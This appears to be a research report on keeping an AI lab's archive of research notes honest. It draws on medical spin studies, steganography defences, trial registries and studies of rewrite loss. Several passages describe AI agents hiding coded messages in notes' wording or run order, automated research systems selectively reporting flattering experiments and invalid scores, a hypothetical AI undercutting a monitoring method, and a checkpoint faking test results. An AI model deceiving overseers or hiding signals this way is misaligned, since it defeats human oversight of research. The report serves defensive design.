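| Form of spin | Example from medicine | Possible equivalent in a research note |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported methods | Authors call a trial "double-blind" although patients or doctors could probably tell who got the drug | The author presents a measure chosen after seeing the scores as the planned one |
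| Misreported results | Authors report the outcomes that reached statistical significance and leave out the others | The author reports the best runs and omits the ones that got worse |
| Misinterpretation | Authors find a 5 per cent reduction in risk and conclude that the programme helps elderly people live safely and independently | The author treats a gain seen on one machine as a general effect |
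| Rhetoric | Authors call their own evidence "strong" and dismiss earlier work as flawed | The author calls a small gain "promising" |

Spin is common in medical journals. Boutron and Ravaud cite a review of trials whose main outcome showed no statistically significant benefit, meaning that any difference could easily be due to chance. More than half of the trials' abstracts had spin in their conclusions.

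### How much spin sways doctors and patients

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) tested how spin affects readers. They took 30 published abstracts whose conclusions made a cancer treatment look useful, although the trial had failed to show a significant benefit on its main outcome. They rewrote each abstract without the spin, keeping it within 25 words of the original length, and replaced the drug names with labels such as "treatment A". Then they randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, half reading an original and half a rewritten version.

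The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients on a scale from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports average scores of 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference was 0.71 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. Readers of the spun abstracts also rated the trials as less rigorous, by 0.59 points. They may have noticed a problem and still thought better of the treatment.

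These readers were specialists who ran trials, wrote them up or reviewed grant applications. Patients reacted more strongly to spin. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues gave 900 people, nearly all patients, a news story with or without spin. Spin raised the expected benefit by 1.7 points for stories about animal and laboratory studies, 1.8 for early human trials and 2.3 for later randomised trials. The researchers suggest that patients reacted more strongly because specialists interpret research better, news stories contain more spin, and abstracts at least give figures a reader can check.

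A Japanese trial supports the idea that figures help. Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues (2019) gave primary care doctors abstracts with or without an overstated conclusion, and added the main outcome wherever the original abstract had failed to report it properly. They report in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* that the doctors judged the conclusions soundly whether or not they were overstated. This seems a little generous, since 127 of the 286 doctors who saw an overstated conclusion still rated its validity at least 5 out of 10. The trial used only four abstracts, but it suggests that an archive might gain more from putting the full counts next to a claim than from toning the claim down.

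### Language models are easier to sway

Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave the same 30 pairs of abstracts to 22 language models and asked them the questions from the 2014 trial. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points more beneficial when the abstract contained spin, nearly five times the difference in the clinicians' ratings. Every model showed a larger difference than the clinicians did.

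Some gap is reasonable, because the two versions of an abstract don't report exactly the same results, and a reader who sees only the more favourable figures should be a little more hopeful. But this was equally true for the clinicians. A better reason for caution is that the models date mostly from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

When asked to identify spin, the models classified abstracts correctly 67 per cent of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 97 per cent of the time. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the spun treatments 2.5 points higher when asked only about their benefit. This matters for a research archive because a later session usually opens a note to decide what to try next, with no instruction to look for slant.

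Changing the prompt reduced the gap considerably. When Yun and colleagues told the models whether each abstract contained spin, the average gap fell to 1.94 points. Giving each model its own earlier verdict on spin instead lowered it only to 2.59. The best method reduced the gap to 1.14 points by asking the model to judge both the spin and the treatment's benefit in a single answer, and to be more sceptical if it found spin. One small medical model overcorrected and rated treatments in the spun abstracts 1.29 points lower than the others.

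### Slant that a rewrite keeps or adds

A rewriter has to read the text first, so it may pass on any slant it fails to notice. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models summarise the abstracts in language a ten-year-old could follow, then had three models rate the treatments from the summaries alone. Treatments scored 2.47, 3.59 or 4.32 points higher when the summaries came from spun abstracts, depending on which model did the rating. These gaps are about as large as those for the original abstracts.

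One summary of a leukaemia abstract with spin correctly reported that survival was about the same with and without the treatment, but added that girls did better than boys and that using the treatment "was a good thing for survival". When the same model summarised the version without spin, it concluded that the treatment was no better than the regular medicine. No human raters assessed the summaries, and Yun and colleagues could not tell whether the models had amplified the spin or only reproduced it.

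Summarisers can also add their own slant. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined 15,499 one-sentence news summaries by 27 systems, and counted a summary as framed if its wording, emphasis or omissions favoured one interpretation of the events. In one example, a journalist wrote that shops in South Africa sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages, while a model's summary of the same article described a "growing scandal".

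Larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude often framed their summaries more than journalists did, even for health and science stories, where journalists framed 31 per cent of their summaries. Some of the slant may have come from the articles, which Pastorino and Moosavi did not score separately. Models with extra training on the journalists' plain summaries framed less, which suggests that developers could train a rewriter to do the same.

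The direction of the added slant varies. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that most of the models tested changed the framing of interviews and product reviews in 14.5 to 16 per cent of summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5 per cent. With product reviews, the models tended to play down praise. A laboratory that measured its rewriter's bias on one kind of text therefore could not assume the same bias on research notes.

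### What a neutral rewrite could do for the example note

The table compares what the rewriter could do to neutralise the slanted learning-rate note if it had only the note and if it also had the experiment's logs.

| In the slanted note | Possible change from the note alone | Possible change with the logs |
|---|---|---|
| "looks promising" | Delete it | Give the average change, about 0.3 points |
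| "as much as 2 points" | Write "the largest gain was 2 points" | Add that gains ranged from 1.5 to 2 points |
| "several runs" | Point out that the number is missing | Write "3 of 10 runs" |
| "Most of the other runs held steady" | Point out that this leaves some runs unexplained | Add that 5 runs barely changed and 2 fell by about 1 point |
| No mention of the shared machine | None | Add that all 3 good runs used the same machine, if the logs record it |
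| "The natural next step is to scale it up" | Write "the author recommends scaling it up" | Suggest repeating the test on other machines first |

The average of 0.3 points assumes that the five flat runs cancel out. The three good runs then add about 5.25 points in total and the two bad ones subtract 2, leaving 3.25 points over ten runs. A reader who remembers "2 points" would expect an effect about six times this average.

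With the note alone, the rewriter can remove the rhetoric and point out some of the gaps. It can point out the missing runs only because the author mentioned "most of the other runs". Without that sentence, nothing in the note would hint at the seven runs that brought no clear gain. A cautious rewriter would have to leave such omissions alone. *Beyond Similarity* (2026), for instance, instructs the model to neutralise Wikipedia sentences using only information already in the sentence, and to leave the sentence unchanged if it can't.

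The people who rewrote the cancer abstracts had information beyond the abstracts themselves. In an example that Yun and colleagues reproduce, the spun abstract described a breast cancer drug and the comparison drug as equally effective. The rewritten version described the drug as "not more effective" and added two results that were missing from the original and could not be inferred from it: the time until treatment failed, which did not differ significantly, and the number of deaths in each group.

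Yun and colleagues also had GPT-4o remove the spin from 150 abstracts in orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, following the instructions that the human rewriters had used. The average gap between the spun and rewritten versions was 1.99 points, compared with 3.38 for the human rewrites. Yun and colleagues suspect the gap was smaller because GPT-4o left more of the spin in place, but these abstracts may also have had less spin to begin with.

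Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, found a similar limit when they asked OpenAI's o1 model whether 250 cancer trials had met their main goal. The model was right 92 per cent of the time when given only the conclusions, and 97 per cent of the time when also given the methods and results. It misclassified ten failed trials as successes from the conclusions but classified them correctly from the full abstract. In six of those ten, the conclusions did not mention the main outcome.

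The closest evidence on AI research comes from *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025). It examines how two systems that carry out machine learning projects from idea to finished paper choose which of their experiments to report. The choice should not depend on scores on the test set, the data held back for a final check. The researchers took sets of five experiments and swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 then chose that experiment 49 per cent of the time, having never chosen it before the swap. Agent Laboratory chose it 10 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent.

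A system that picks results this way will overstate its success even without any intention to deceive. Both systems also sometimes tested their methods on a small sample of the data, or on made-up data, without mentioning it in the paper. Luo and colleagues had deliberately mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples, so valid scores should not have exceeded about 80 or 70 per cent respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent in three of its 20 runs.

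Luo and colleagues then had another model look for selective reporting in 200 projects, half of which contained it. When given only the paper, the model caught 32 per cent of the cases and wrongly flagged 25 per cent of the clean projects, which is barely better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 67 per cent and wrongly flagged 27 per cent.

A laboratory could give its rewriter the logs, but the rewriter would then be writing a second report on the experiment. It would need to understand the experiment well enough to see that a shared machine matters, whereas Roger and Greenblatt wanted a paraphraser too weak to recognise the author's codes. Leaving the gaps unfilled also harms later research. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that AI research systems build on whatever they can retrieve, and they cannot retrieve a failed result that nobody recorded.

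A rewriter that cannot restore what is missing could at least add a warning. In the 2019 news trials, the rewriters added standard cautions, such as that fewer than 1 per cent of drugs tested on animals or cells reach patients. But they also removed spin from the same stories, so the trials do not show how much the cautions contributed. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues tested warnings separately in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (2014). They added a sentence or two on limitations to 30 abstracts and found no clear effect on 300 clinicians, whose average confidence in the results was 4.4 out of 10 with the addition and 4.6 without. A stock warning on every research note might have just as little effect.

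### Whose idea of a fair account?

To neutralise a note, the rewriter has to decide what a fair version would be, and even careful people find this hard. For example, the rewritten breast cancer abstract added results but also left out the finding that the cancer shrank, or stayed stable for at least 24 weeks, in 42.2 per cent of patients on the new drug and 36.1 per cent on the other. The difference was not significant, but some readers would want the figures. The trial was compatible with anything from a 26 per cent lower rate of progression to a 14 per cent higher one, and neither "as effective" nor "not more effective" conveys that uncertainty well.

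Wikipedia has a written policy on neutrality and many editors who enforce it, yet people still disagree about how to apply it. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024) cites an experiment on sentences that editors had corrected by changing a single biased word. Other people identified the word only 37 per cent of the time. A later system, trained on the editors' corrections, matched the editor's rewrite in 46 per cent of cases. Its other rewrites may have been just as fair, but then the rewriter still has to choose among several neutral versions.

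A rewriter could also weaken a warning that deserves strong words. Suppose an AI researcher writes:

> Do not reuse this checkpoint. It learned to fake its test results, and the fault came back each time I tried to train it out.

A rewriter that treats forceful language as bias might return:

> This checkpoint showed some irregularities in its test results, which further training did not fully resolve.

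The second version sounds more balanced but is much less useful. "Fake" was an accurate description of what happened, and the instruction not to reuse the checkpoint was the point of the note. Models do seem to drift towards neutrality. Abdulhai and colleagues found that when people relied heavily on AI to write essays, the essays shifted strongly from arguing for or against something to staying neutral.

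The medical research also covers only authors who oversell a treatment. An AI author might instead want to undersell something, such as a new method for monitoring AI agents. It could call a real improvement "modest", dwell on the one run that failed and recommend moving on to other work. A rewriter told to delete enthusiasm and add caution would leave this slant in place or make it worse.

Some laboratories might prefer to rewrite only the notes that a detector marks as slanted. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* describes a detector that caught all the spin in a set of 60 reference abstracts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of those without spin. If it did equally well on 1,000 research notes of which 100 were slanted, it would flag those 100 and 81 of the other 900, so nearly half of the flagged notes would not need rewriting.

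Alternatively, the laboratory could leave the notes as they are and prompt each later session to check a note for slant before relying on it, as in Yun and colleagues' most successful test. This would preserve warnings and evidence, though it could not supply missing runs. The prompt might also make readers too suspicious. In the Japanese trial, doctors who had led research were more likely than the others to give overstated conclusions a suitably low score (67 per cent against 49 per cent), but less likely to give sound conclusions a suitably high one (50 per cent against 60 per cent).

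## Fixed formats: lessons from network traffic and clinical trial registries

A rewriter cannot restore runs that a note leaves out, but a format can require the author to report them. An ordinary template only lists the topics to cover, while a canonical format also fixes every choice that makes no difference to the reader, such as the order of the runs or the number of decimal places.

### Counting the free choices

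The designer of a format can count the choices it leaves open. If an author may pick any of *n* equally acceptable options, the pick can carry log₂ *n* bits. Suppose a note lists eight runs in whatever order the author likes. There are 8! = 40,320 possible orders, so the list can carry

log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits.

That is about as much as a 5-kilobyte note would carry after paraphrasing, at the 2023 rate of 3 bits per kilobyte. If the format requires sorting the runs by score, only one order is acceptable, so the list carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

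Sorting works only if the author does not control the values used to sort. If runs are sorted by name and the author picks the names, the author can still choose the order. Two runs with the same rounded score also need a tie-breaking rule, perhaps based on a seed that software assigned.

The same arithmetic applies to examples. If 20 runs are equally good and the author shows one in detail, that choice can carry log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. A rule such as "show the run with the lowest seed" removes those bits and also prevents the author from picking the run with the most flattering curve. Bits from independent choices add up, so an author who can also choose between four equivalent units and three levels of rounding has another log₂ 12 ≈ 3.6 bits.

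No formatting rule can remove choices that matter to the reader. If an agent could sensibly test any of 50 learning rates, its choice can carry up to 5.6 bits, and an accurate record has to include the rate it chose. This content signal survives both a perfect format and a faithful paraphrase.

### Cleaning internet traffic

Network engineers have dealt with a similar problem. Computers send data over the internet in packets, and each packet starts with a header that holds addresses and other control information. A program can hide data in parts of the header that the receiving computer ignores. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, built an active warden that alters packets as they pass through a network firewall.

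Fisk and colleagues' guiding idea is *minimal requisite fidelity*, a level of accuracy high enough for a message's users but too low for hidden content to survive. How a warden finds that level depends on what it is cleaning. They call a photograph an unstructured carrier, because no formal rules define its meaning. The warden can add noise to the photograph, but only until people start to notice.

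A packet header is a structured carrier. Random noise could ruin it, since a small change to an address sends the packet to the wrong place. But the specification defines how the receiver must treat each field, so the warden can work out which differences matter. For example, the warden can set any bits reserved for future use to zero.

Fisk and colleagues conclude, with what they call high assurance, that a warden can completely eliminate "certain" hidden channels in structured carriers. On a web page about the project, Los Alamos National Laboratory claimed the same for "any" hidden channel. The paper's wording is easier to defend, because a sender can also hide information in packet timing, which header rules do not affect. An AI agent could likewise hide information in when it posts a note. A laboratory could prevent this by releasing notes in batches at set times.

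Xing, Kang and Chen observe in *NetWarden* that existing defences against hidden network channels all reduce performance, and they try to compensate by temporarily speeding up connections. Fixed rules also work less well than changing ones against senders who adapt. A research archive can tolerate some delay, but a template that stays the same for years gives whoever fills it in plenty of time to find what the designer overlooked.

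Ordinary research prose is an unstructured carrier. No specification settles whether "held steady" and "did not move" mean the same thing to a reader, so a paraphraser has to guess. A template turns part of a research note into a structured carrier, but the laboratory has to write the specification. A field for "runs finished" is only useful if everyone agrees on whether a run that crashed and restarted counts once or twice.

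### Shuffling instead of sorting

Cryptographers have another way to deal with free choices. Many encryption methods require the sender to pick random numbers, and a tampered program can pick them to carry a message. In *Cryptographic Reverse Firewalls* (2015), Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz proposed placing a machine between the user's computer and the outside world to alter outgoing and incoming messages. This *reverse firewall* must keep a correctly working protocol usable, preserve its security even if the computer is compromised, and prevent the computer from leaking information.

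A simplified example shows how it can stop a leak. The program sends a number *r* between 0 and *N* − 1, which it should have chosen at random. The firewall draws its own random number *s* from the same range and passes on

r′ = (r + s) mod N,

where "mod *N*" means that the count starts again from 0 after *N* − 1. Whatever *r* was, every value of *r*′ is now equally likely, so a recipient who doesn't know *s* learns nothing from it. The protocol has to be of a kind that still works with the altered number.

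Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz contrast this with the earlier canonical approach of Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, who designed encryption that leaves the sender no choice of ciphertext. They regard the two approaches as complementary.

Sorting the list of eight runs or shuffling it at random would remove all 15.3 bits the author could hide in the order. A sorted list is easier to check, because anyone can see whether it is in order. A shuffled list looks the same whether the shuffler was honest or used the order to send a message. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz address this by requiring that users can put several firewalls in a row, so that one correct firewall is enough. Drawing lots would also suit the choice among 20 equally good runs, since an author who knows in advance which run the note will show could give that run special treatment.

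The reverse firewall needs no secrets and sees only the messages and public information. A program that sorts or shuffles runs is also simple and does not need to understand the research, so it avoids the paraphraser's trade-off between trustworthiness and ability. The program does not help against an author who enters a false result. Chakraborty, Dziembowski and Nielsen note in *Reverse Firewalls for Actively Secure MPCs* that work on these firewalls typically assumes that a tampered device still does its visible job correctly.

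### Outcome switching in registered trials

Medicine has tried to fix the content of reports as well as their form. A trial registry is a public database in which researchers state, before a trial starts, what they will measure. The primary outcome is the main measure of success, and secondary outcomes are the others. Without such a plan, researchers can measure many things and report whichever turned out well. Suppose they test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking significant by luck. The chance that at least one does is

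1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

*Outcome switching*, a form of spin, means changing the reported outcomes without telling the reader. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked how common it was in five leading medical journals, all listed as endorsing the CONSORT guidelines on what a trial report must contain. They compared all 67 trials the journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the plans researchers had filed beforehand.

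Of these trials, 58 had discrepancies that needed a correction. The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial. In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where most trials had a public protocol, the articles correctly reported 27 of 28 primary outcomes but only 190 of 404 secondary ones.

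Goldacre and colleagues also cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier comparisons. In the median comparison, 31 per cent of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of the 27 examined how switching outcomes affected statistical significance, and found that it favoured significant results in half the trials.

These figures show that a lot of selective reporting remained even with a public plan and a reporting guideline. Neither project had a comparison group, so the figures do not show how much worse reporting would have been without registries. The plans made it possible to detect the switching, but somebody had to spend between one and seven hours checking each trial, and somebody had to act on the result. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals 58 correction letters, and the journals published 23. Two of the five journals rejected every letter.

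Some editors, including those at *Annals of Internal Medicine*, objected to treating the original plan as binding. The *Annals* editors wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". A plan can indeed turn out to be poor, but CONSORT allows researchers to change it if they declare and explain the change. Other editors said they lacked space for all the planned outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unplanned ones they printed.

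An AI laboratory could do better because software can compare a plan with the logs in seconds and reject a note that doesn't match. Chen and colleagues' frozen mini-papers already supply such a plan. The archive should also hold only one plan per experiment, since one clinical trial had three different sets of planned outcomes in two registries and a protocol from the same period. The plan should define each measure exactly. Editors at the *New England Journal* confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it, and an AI researcher could just as easily confuse the accuracy at the end of training with the best accuracy during training.

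The risk that someone will write the plan after seeing the result is greater in AI research than in medicine. Nobody can secretly run a large clinical trial and then register it, but an agent may be able to run a small experiment in minutes, look at the result and then file a plan to match. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to give computing time only to runs that already have a plan.

### A template for the learning-rate note

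The revised template below for the invented note adds a frozen plan and a record of the machine used for each run. A script takes the results from the experiment's logs.

| Field | Filled in by | Entry | What it removes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned outcome | Author, before the first run | Average change in accuracy on the arithmetic set over 10 runs | Picking a measure after seeing the scores | Which experiment and measure to plan |
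| All runs, sorted by seed | Script | 10 rows giving seed, machine and change in accuracy | Missing failures and codes in the order | Runs that bypass the logs |
| Summary | Script | Average +0.3 points; 3 runs up, 5 flat, 2 down | "As much as 2 points" | The cut-off for "flat", here 0.5 points |
| Changes from the plan | Script | None | Undeclared switching | The reasons for a change |
| Next step | Author, from three options | Repeat | Persuasive wording | Up to 1.6 bits per note |
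| Remarks, up to 200 characters | Author | "All three good runs used one machine, which may be the cause. Try others first." | Only length | Slant and codes of every kind |

The author who wanted the method to go ahead would now have to submit the same figures as the honest author. They could still select "scale up" as the next step and praise the method in the remarks, but the reader would see an average gain of 0.3 points and two failures just above.

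The choice of planned outcome needs limits. If an author can plan to report the largest gain instead of the average, the script will report 2 points. The laboratory could offer a short list of permitted measures, although a new kind of experiment might need one that isn't on the list.

The number of runs is another open choice. An author who may plan anything from 5 to 20 runs has 16 options, which can encode 4 bits. Requiring ten runs every time would remove those bits, but it would waste computing time on clear results and provide too few runs for noisy ones. The designer has to decide whether removing 4 bits justifies these drawbacks.

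Listing the machine for each run lets a reader spot the pattern even if the author doesn't mention it. But the designer included that column only because this example had shown the need for it. In the next experiment, the hidden cause might be a software update or a damaged data file, and a record without free text would have nowhere to put it.

The remarks field therefore has to exist, and it is the weakest part of the template. At the rate Roger and Greenblatt estimated for maths answers, the author's wording and content choices in 200 characters could carry about 140 bits, likely several times more than the other fields the author fills in. A trusted paraphraser could rewrite just the remarks. If 3 bits per kilobyte survived paraphrasing, less than 1 bit would get through on average, though a code based on which concern the author raises would probably survive.

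Authors also tend to put whatever the other fields exclude, such as unusual findings, in the free-text remarks. Readers who learn that the interesting material is there may read the remarks first. The laboratory could show the remarks only after the figures, and leave them out for sessions that need only the figures. It could also review the remarks regularly and add a field when the same kind of comment keeps appearing, as it might have done for machines.

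### Record formats in 2026

AI research systems already fix parts of their records, mostly to make the work easier to run and reuse. Fortune (2026) describes autoresearch, a loop by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent runs one experiment after another. Karpathy set the measure to optimise, a time limit for each experiment and what the agent may not change. Fixing these in advance also makes it harder for an agent to choose a flattering measure later or give a favoured method extra time.

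*The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller format, the agent-native research artifact. At the end of each session, an AI agent reviews the conversation and sorts what happened into seven types of entry, including decisions, experiments, claims and dead ends. For a dead end, the agent must record the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. For each claim, it must cite the supporting experiments and specify what would disprove the claim. It puts observations that don't yet fit a type in a staging area.

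Agents that used these records answered 93.7 per cent of questions about past research correctly, compared with 72.4 per cent for agents that used ordinary papers and code. Part of the gain probably came from extra content, because Liu and colleagues also drew on sources such as expert checklists and logs of failed runs to build the records. When the original machine learning paper contained the answer, the gap was 7 points.

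The records of failure had mixed effects on new work. In five open-ended tasks, agents with the structured record always made a useful first move sooner, but they got the better final result in only three. In one of the other two, the agent stuck to a design that the record recommended, while the comparison agent found a better one that the record didn't mention. If an honest record can keep an agent from finding a better design, a slanted one in the same format might too.

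This format removes hedges and subjective wording, but it is not canonical. An AI agent still writes the entries in its own words and decides which events to record, so it could hide signals in both the wording and the content. Removing hedges also risks turning "may be the cause" into "is the cause."

He, Liu and Chen (2026), in *From Prose to Properties*, tested how much of a research record could fit a stricter format. Their tool, ARATest, requires each claim to have a typed declaration specifying what the claim compares, in which cases and with what tolerance. Fixed code then checks the claim against the result tables. An AI agent went through 243 claims, mostly from machine learning papers, and for each one either wrote a declaration or recorded why it had not. Only 54 claims (22 per cent) got a declaration that an AI reviewer accepted as faithful and that the tool could fully connect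 to the evidence.

He and colleagues also sorted 136 of the claims by type, and 31 matched none of the types in their catalogue. These included theorems, explanations of how something works, correlations and growth rates. Simple comparisons may be more common in research notes than in published papers, so a larger share of a note's claims might fit. But they designed the catalogue using these claims, and new claims could fit less well.

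Strict checking works well when a claim fits the format. ARATest caught all 553 errors that He and colleagues planted in result tables, with no false alarms on 19 valid controls. Two language-model judges caught 342 and 319 of the errors. ARATest also flagged one paper's claim that a method trained 8.4 times faster, because the times in the paper's table gave a ratio of 8.66. The paper's authors confirmed the error.

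Four of the eight contradictions that ARATest found in the existing records came from the conversion into the structured format, not from the papers. In one table, the AI doing the conversion had swapped two column headings. Such errors are a good reason to have a script copy figures directly from the logs. A fixed format also provides no way to judge whether a claim's limits are fair. One claim held on the four datasets it named but failed on a fifth that the paper openly excluded, and ARATest correctly reported the exclusion without assessing the reason for it.

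Structured records can also become hard for people to read. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that human experts may not be able to follow long agent logs, and that relying mainly on such records could hinder oversight. A one-page template with a few fields avoids much of this problem, but a record of every decision and dead end may not.

### Does a rigid format make the model worse?

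An AI agent might also do worse research if it has to think about a format while working. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) compared ten models' free answers to maths, science and logic problems with their answers in four formats, including JSON, a common way to write labelled data. All six open-weight models did worse on average when asked for a format, by 0.9 to 6.6 percentage points. Three newer closed models did slightly better, by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

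The open-weight models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the closed ones were mostly small or fast versions. The best models of late 2026 will probably lose little or nothing by using a simple template, although results on exam questions are only a rough guide to results on research notes.

Most of the loss came from asking for a format. Software that prevents a model from writing anything outside the format usually added little to the loss, but when it forced GPT-5.4-nano to use XML, another way of labelling data, the model's accuracy in maths fell by 59 points. Instead of solving a problem, the model would fill the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." These responses were correctly formatted, so a check of the format alone would have passed them.

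Long formatting instructions seem to reduce accuracy more than short ones. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), the older model GPT-4o-mini solved 60 per cent of hard maths problems in free text, 51 per cent in a basic JSON mode, and only 34 per cent with a detailed description of the required fields. Letting the model reason first and format the answer afterwards recovered 87 per cent of the lost performance. Lee and colleagues got a similar result with a second model call that only reformatted a free-text answer. It significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2.

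An AI researcher could therefore work and reason freely and fill in the template at the end. The free draft would have to stay out of the archive that later sessions read, because it would bring back every choice the template removed. The laboratory could still keep the drafts in a separate store for auditors.

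## What rewriting destroys: lost detail, dropped caveats and erased evidence

Cleaned-up versions usually lack something that people will later want, which is the only reason to accept the cost and risk of storing the original drafts separately. In the 2023 experiment, paraphrasing lowered the quality of general answers by 8 per cent, and the aggressive paraphraser in the loan experiment got some applicants' finances wrong. Those texts were each rewritten only once, but an archived note may be rewritten many times, for example when a new paraphraser replaces an old one or when a session condenses its memory file to save space.

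### Losses that build up

Suppose each rewrite keeps each detail with probability *p*, whatever happened to the other details or in earlier rewrites. After *n* rewrites, the expected share of details left is *p*ⁿ. If each rewrite keeps 99 per cent, then after 50 rewrites the share is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

A paraphraser that looks excellent on any single note would therefore lose about two details in five.

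*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured such losses in documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and crystallography files. Models made reversible edits and then undid them. For example, a model split a ledger into one file for each type of expense, and then a fresh session merged the files in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. Software scored the result against the original from 0 to 100, ignoring differences that don't affect the meaning, such as 200 grams against 0.2 kilograms. Each test chained ten of these round trips, for a total of 20 edits.

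All 19 models damaged the documents, losing half the content on average. The table gives the scores of five models, along with the final score expected from the first round trip if losses were independent.

| Model | Score after 1 round trip | Score after 10 | Predicted after 10 if losses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
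| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. All five models did better than predicted, because real errors come in clusters. Some documents lost a lot early on, while others stayed almost intact over repeated rounds. About 80 per cent of the total damage came from single round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such drop in 62 per cent of its runs.

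Clustered errors are easy to miss in an archive. Suppose each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of ruining a whole note and otherwise copies it perfectly. After 50 rewrites, the average share of content that survives is still 61 per cent, but 61 per cent of the notes are perfect and the rest are worthless. An operator who checked 20 notes after the first rewrite would find nothing wrong 82 per cent of the time.

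Different models also tend to omit the same information, as they did when answering questions about cancer research papers in *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026). A second paraphraser may therefore drop the same awkward detail as the first, and later rewrites then start from text that lacks it.

Paraphrasing is probably less damaging than the edits that Laban and colleagues tested. In their analysis of GPT 5.2, splitting, merging and classifying did more damage than local changes to the text. Moving old prose notes into a template, or merging a month of notes into one, is closer to those more damaging edits. GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents, ending with a score of 91.4 at about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 59.9 at about 10,000, which is a good reason to rewrite notes one at a time. The strongest models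 mostly altered content instead of deleting it, so checking a note's length would not reveal the damage.

These were leading models in early 2026, and scores had been rising quickly. GPT-4o, 16 months older than GPT 5.4, finished with only 14.7. Newer models will probably lose less, but a model's score on a short test may not reliably predict its score on a long one. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten.

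Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, ran longer chains with much weaker models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In their main experiments, models translated short English texts into another language and back 100 times. In one original news story, a lorry driver was fined because his load of slabs had fallen off and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds of translation through Thai, the story described a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. Translation through French did much less damage. When two models shared the work and each round went through both languages, the original supported only about 6 per cent of the factual statements in the translated text after 10 rounds, and 4 per cent after 100.

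The researchers also had models rephrase 30 English news articles 100 times, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. The articles lost facts steadily, and the loss had not clearly levelled off by the end. Llama 3.1 8B did best, and a chain that mixed three models did worst. In the translation tests, stricter instructions and a lower *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, both reduced the damage. With the temperature close to zero, the texts lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then hardly changed.

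A laboratory can avoid this build-up by making every new version from the original. In the simple calculation, the fiftieth version would then keep 99 per cent of the details instead of 61, because it has been rewritten only once. But that one rewrite can still do damage, and the method only works if the original exists.

### Dropped caveats

Words that limit a claim are especially easy to lose. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They counted a conclusion as broad if it applied a result to a whole category, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Most often, a statement about a specific group or number became one about a whole category. The same change in a research note would turn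 "accuracy rose in 3 of 10 runs" into "a lower learning rate improves accuracy".

Across all the abstracts, summaries had about twice the originals' odds of containing a broad conclusion. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also examined summaries written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ clearly from the articles in their odds of containing a broad conclusion. Summaries of the same articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of the experts' summaries.

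Asking models for accuracy usually led to more summaries with broad conclusions. The table shows how many summaries had a broad conclusion when models summarised 100 medical abstracts, only 20 of which had one themselves.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
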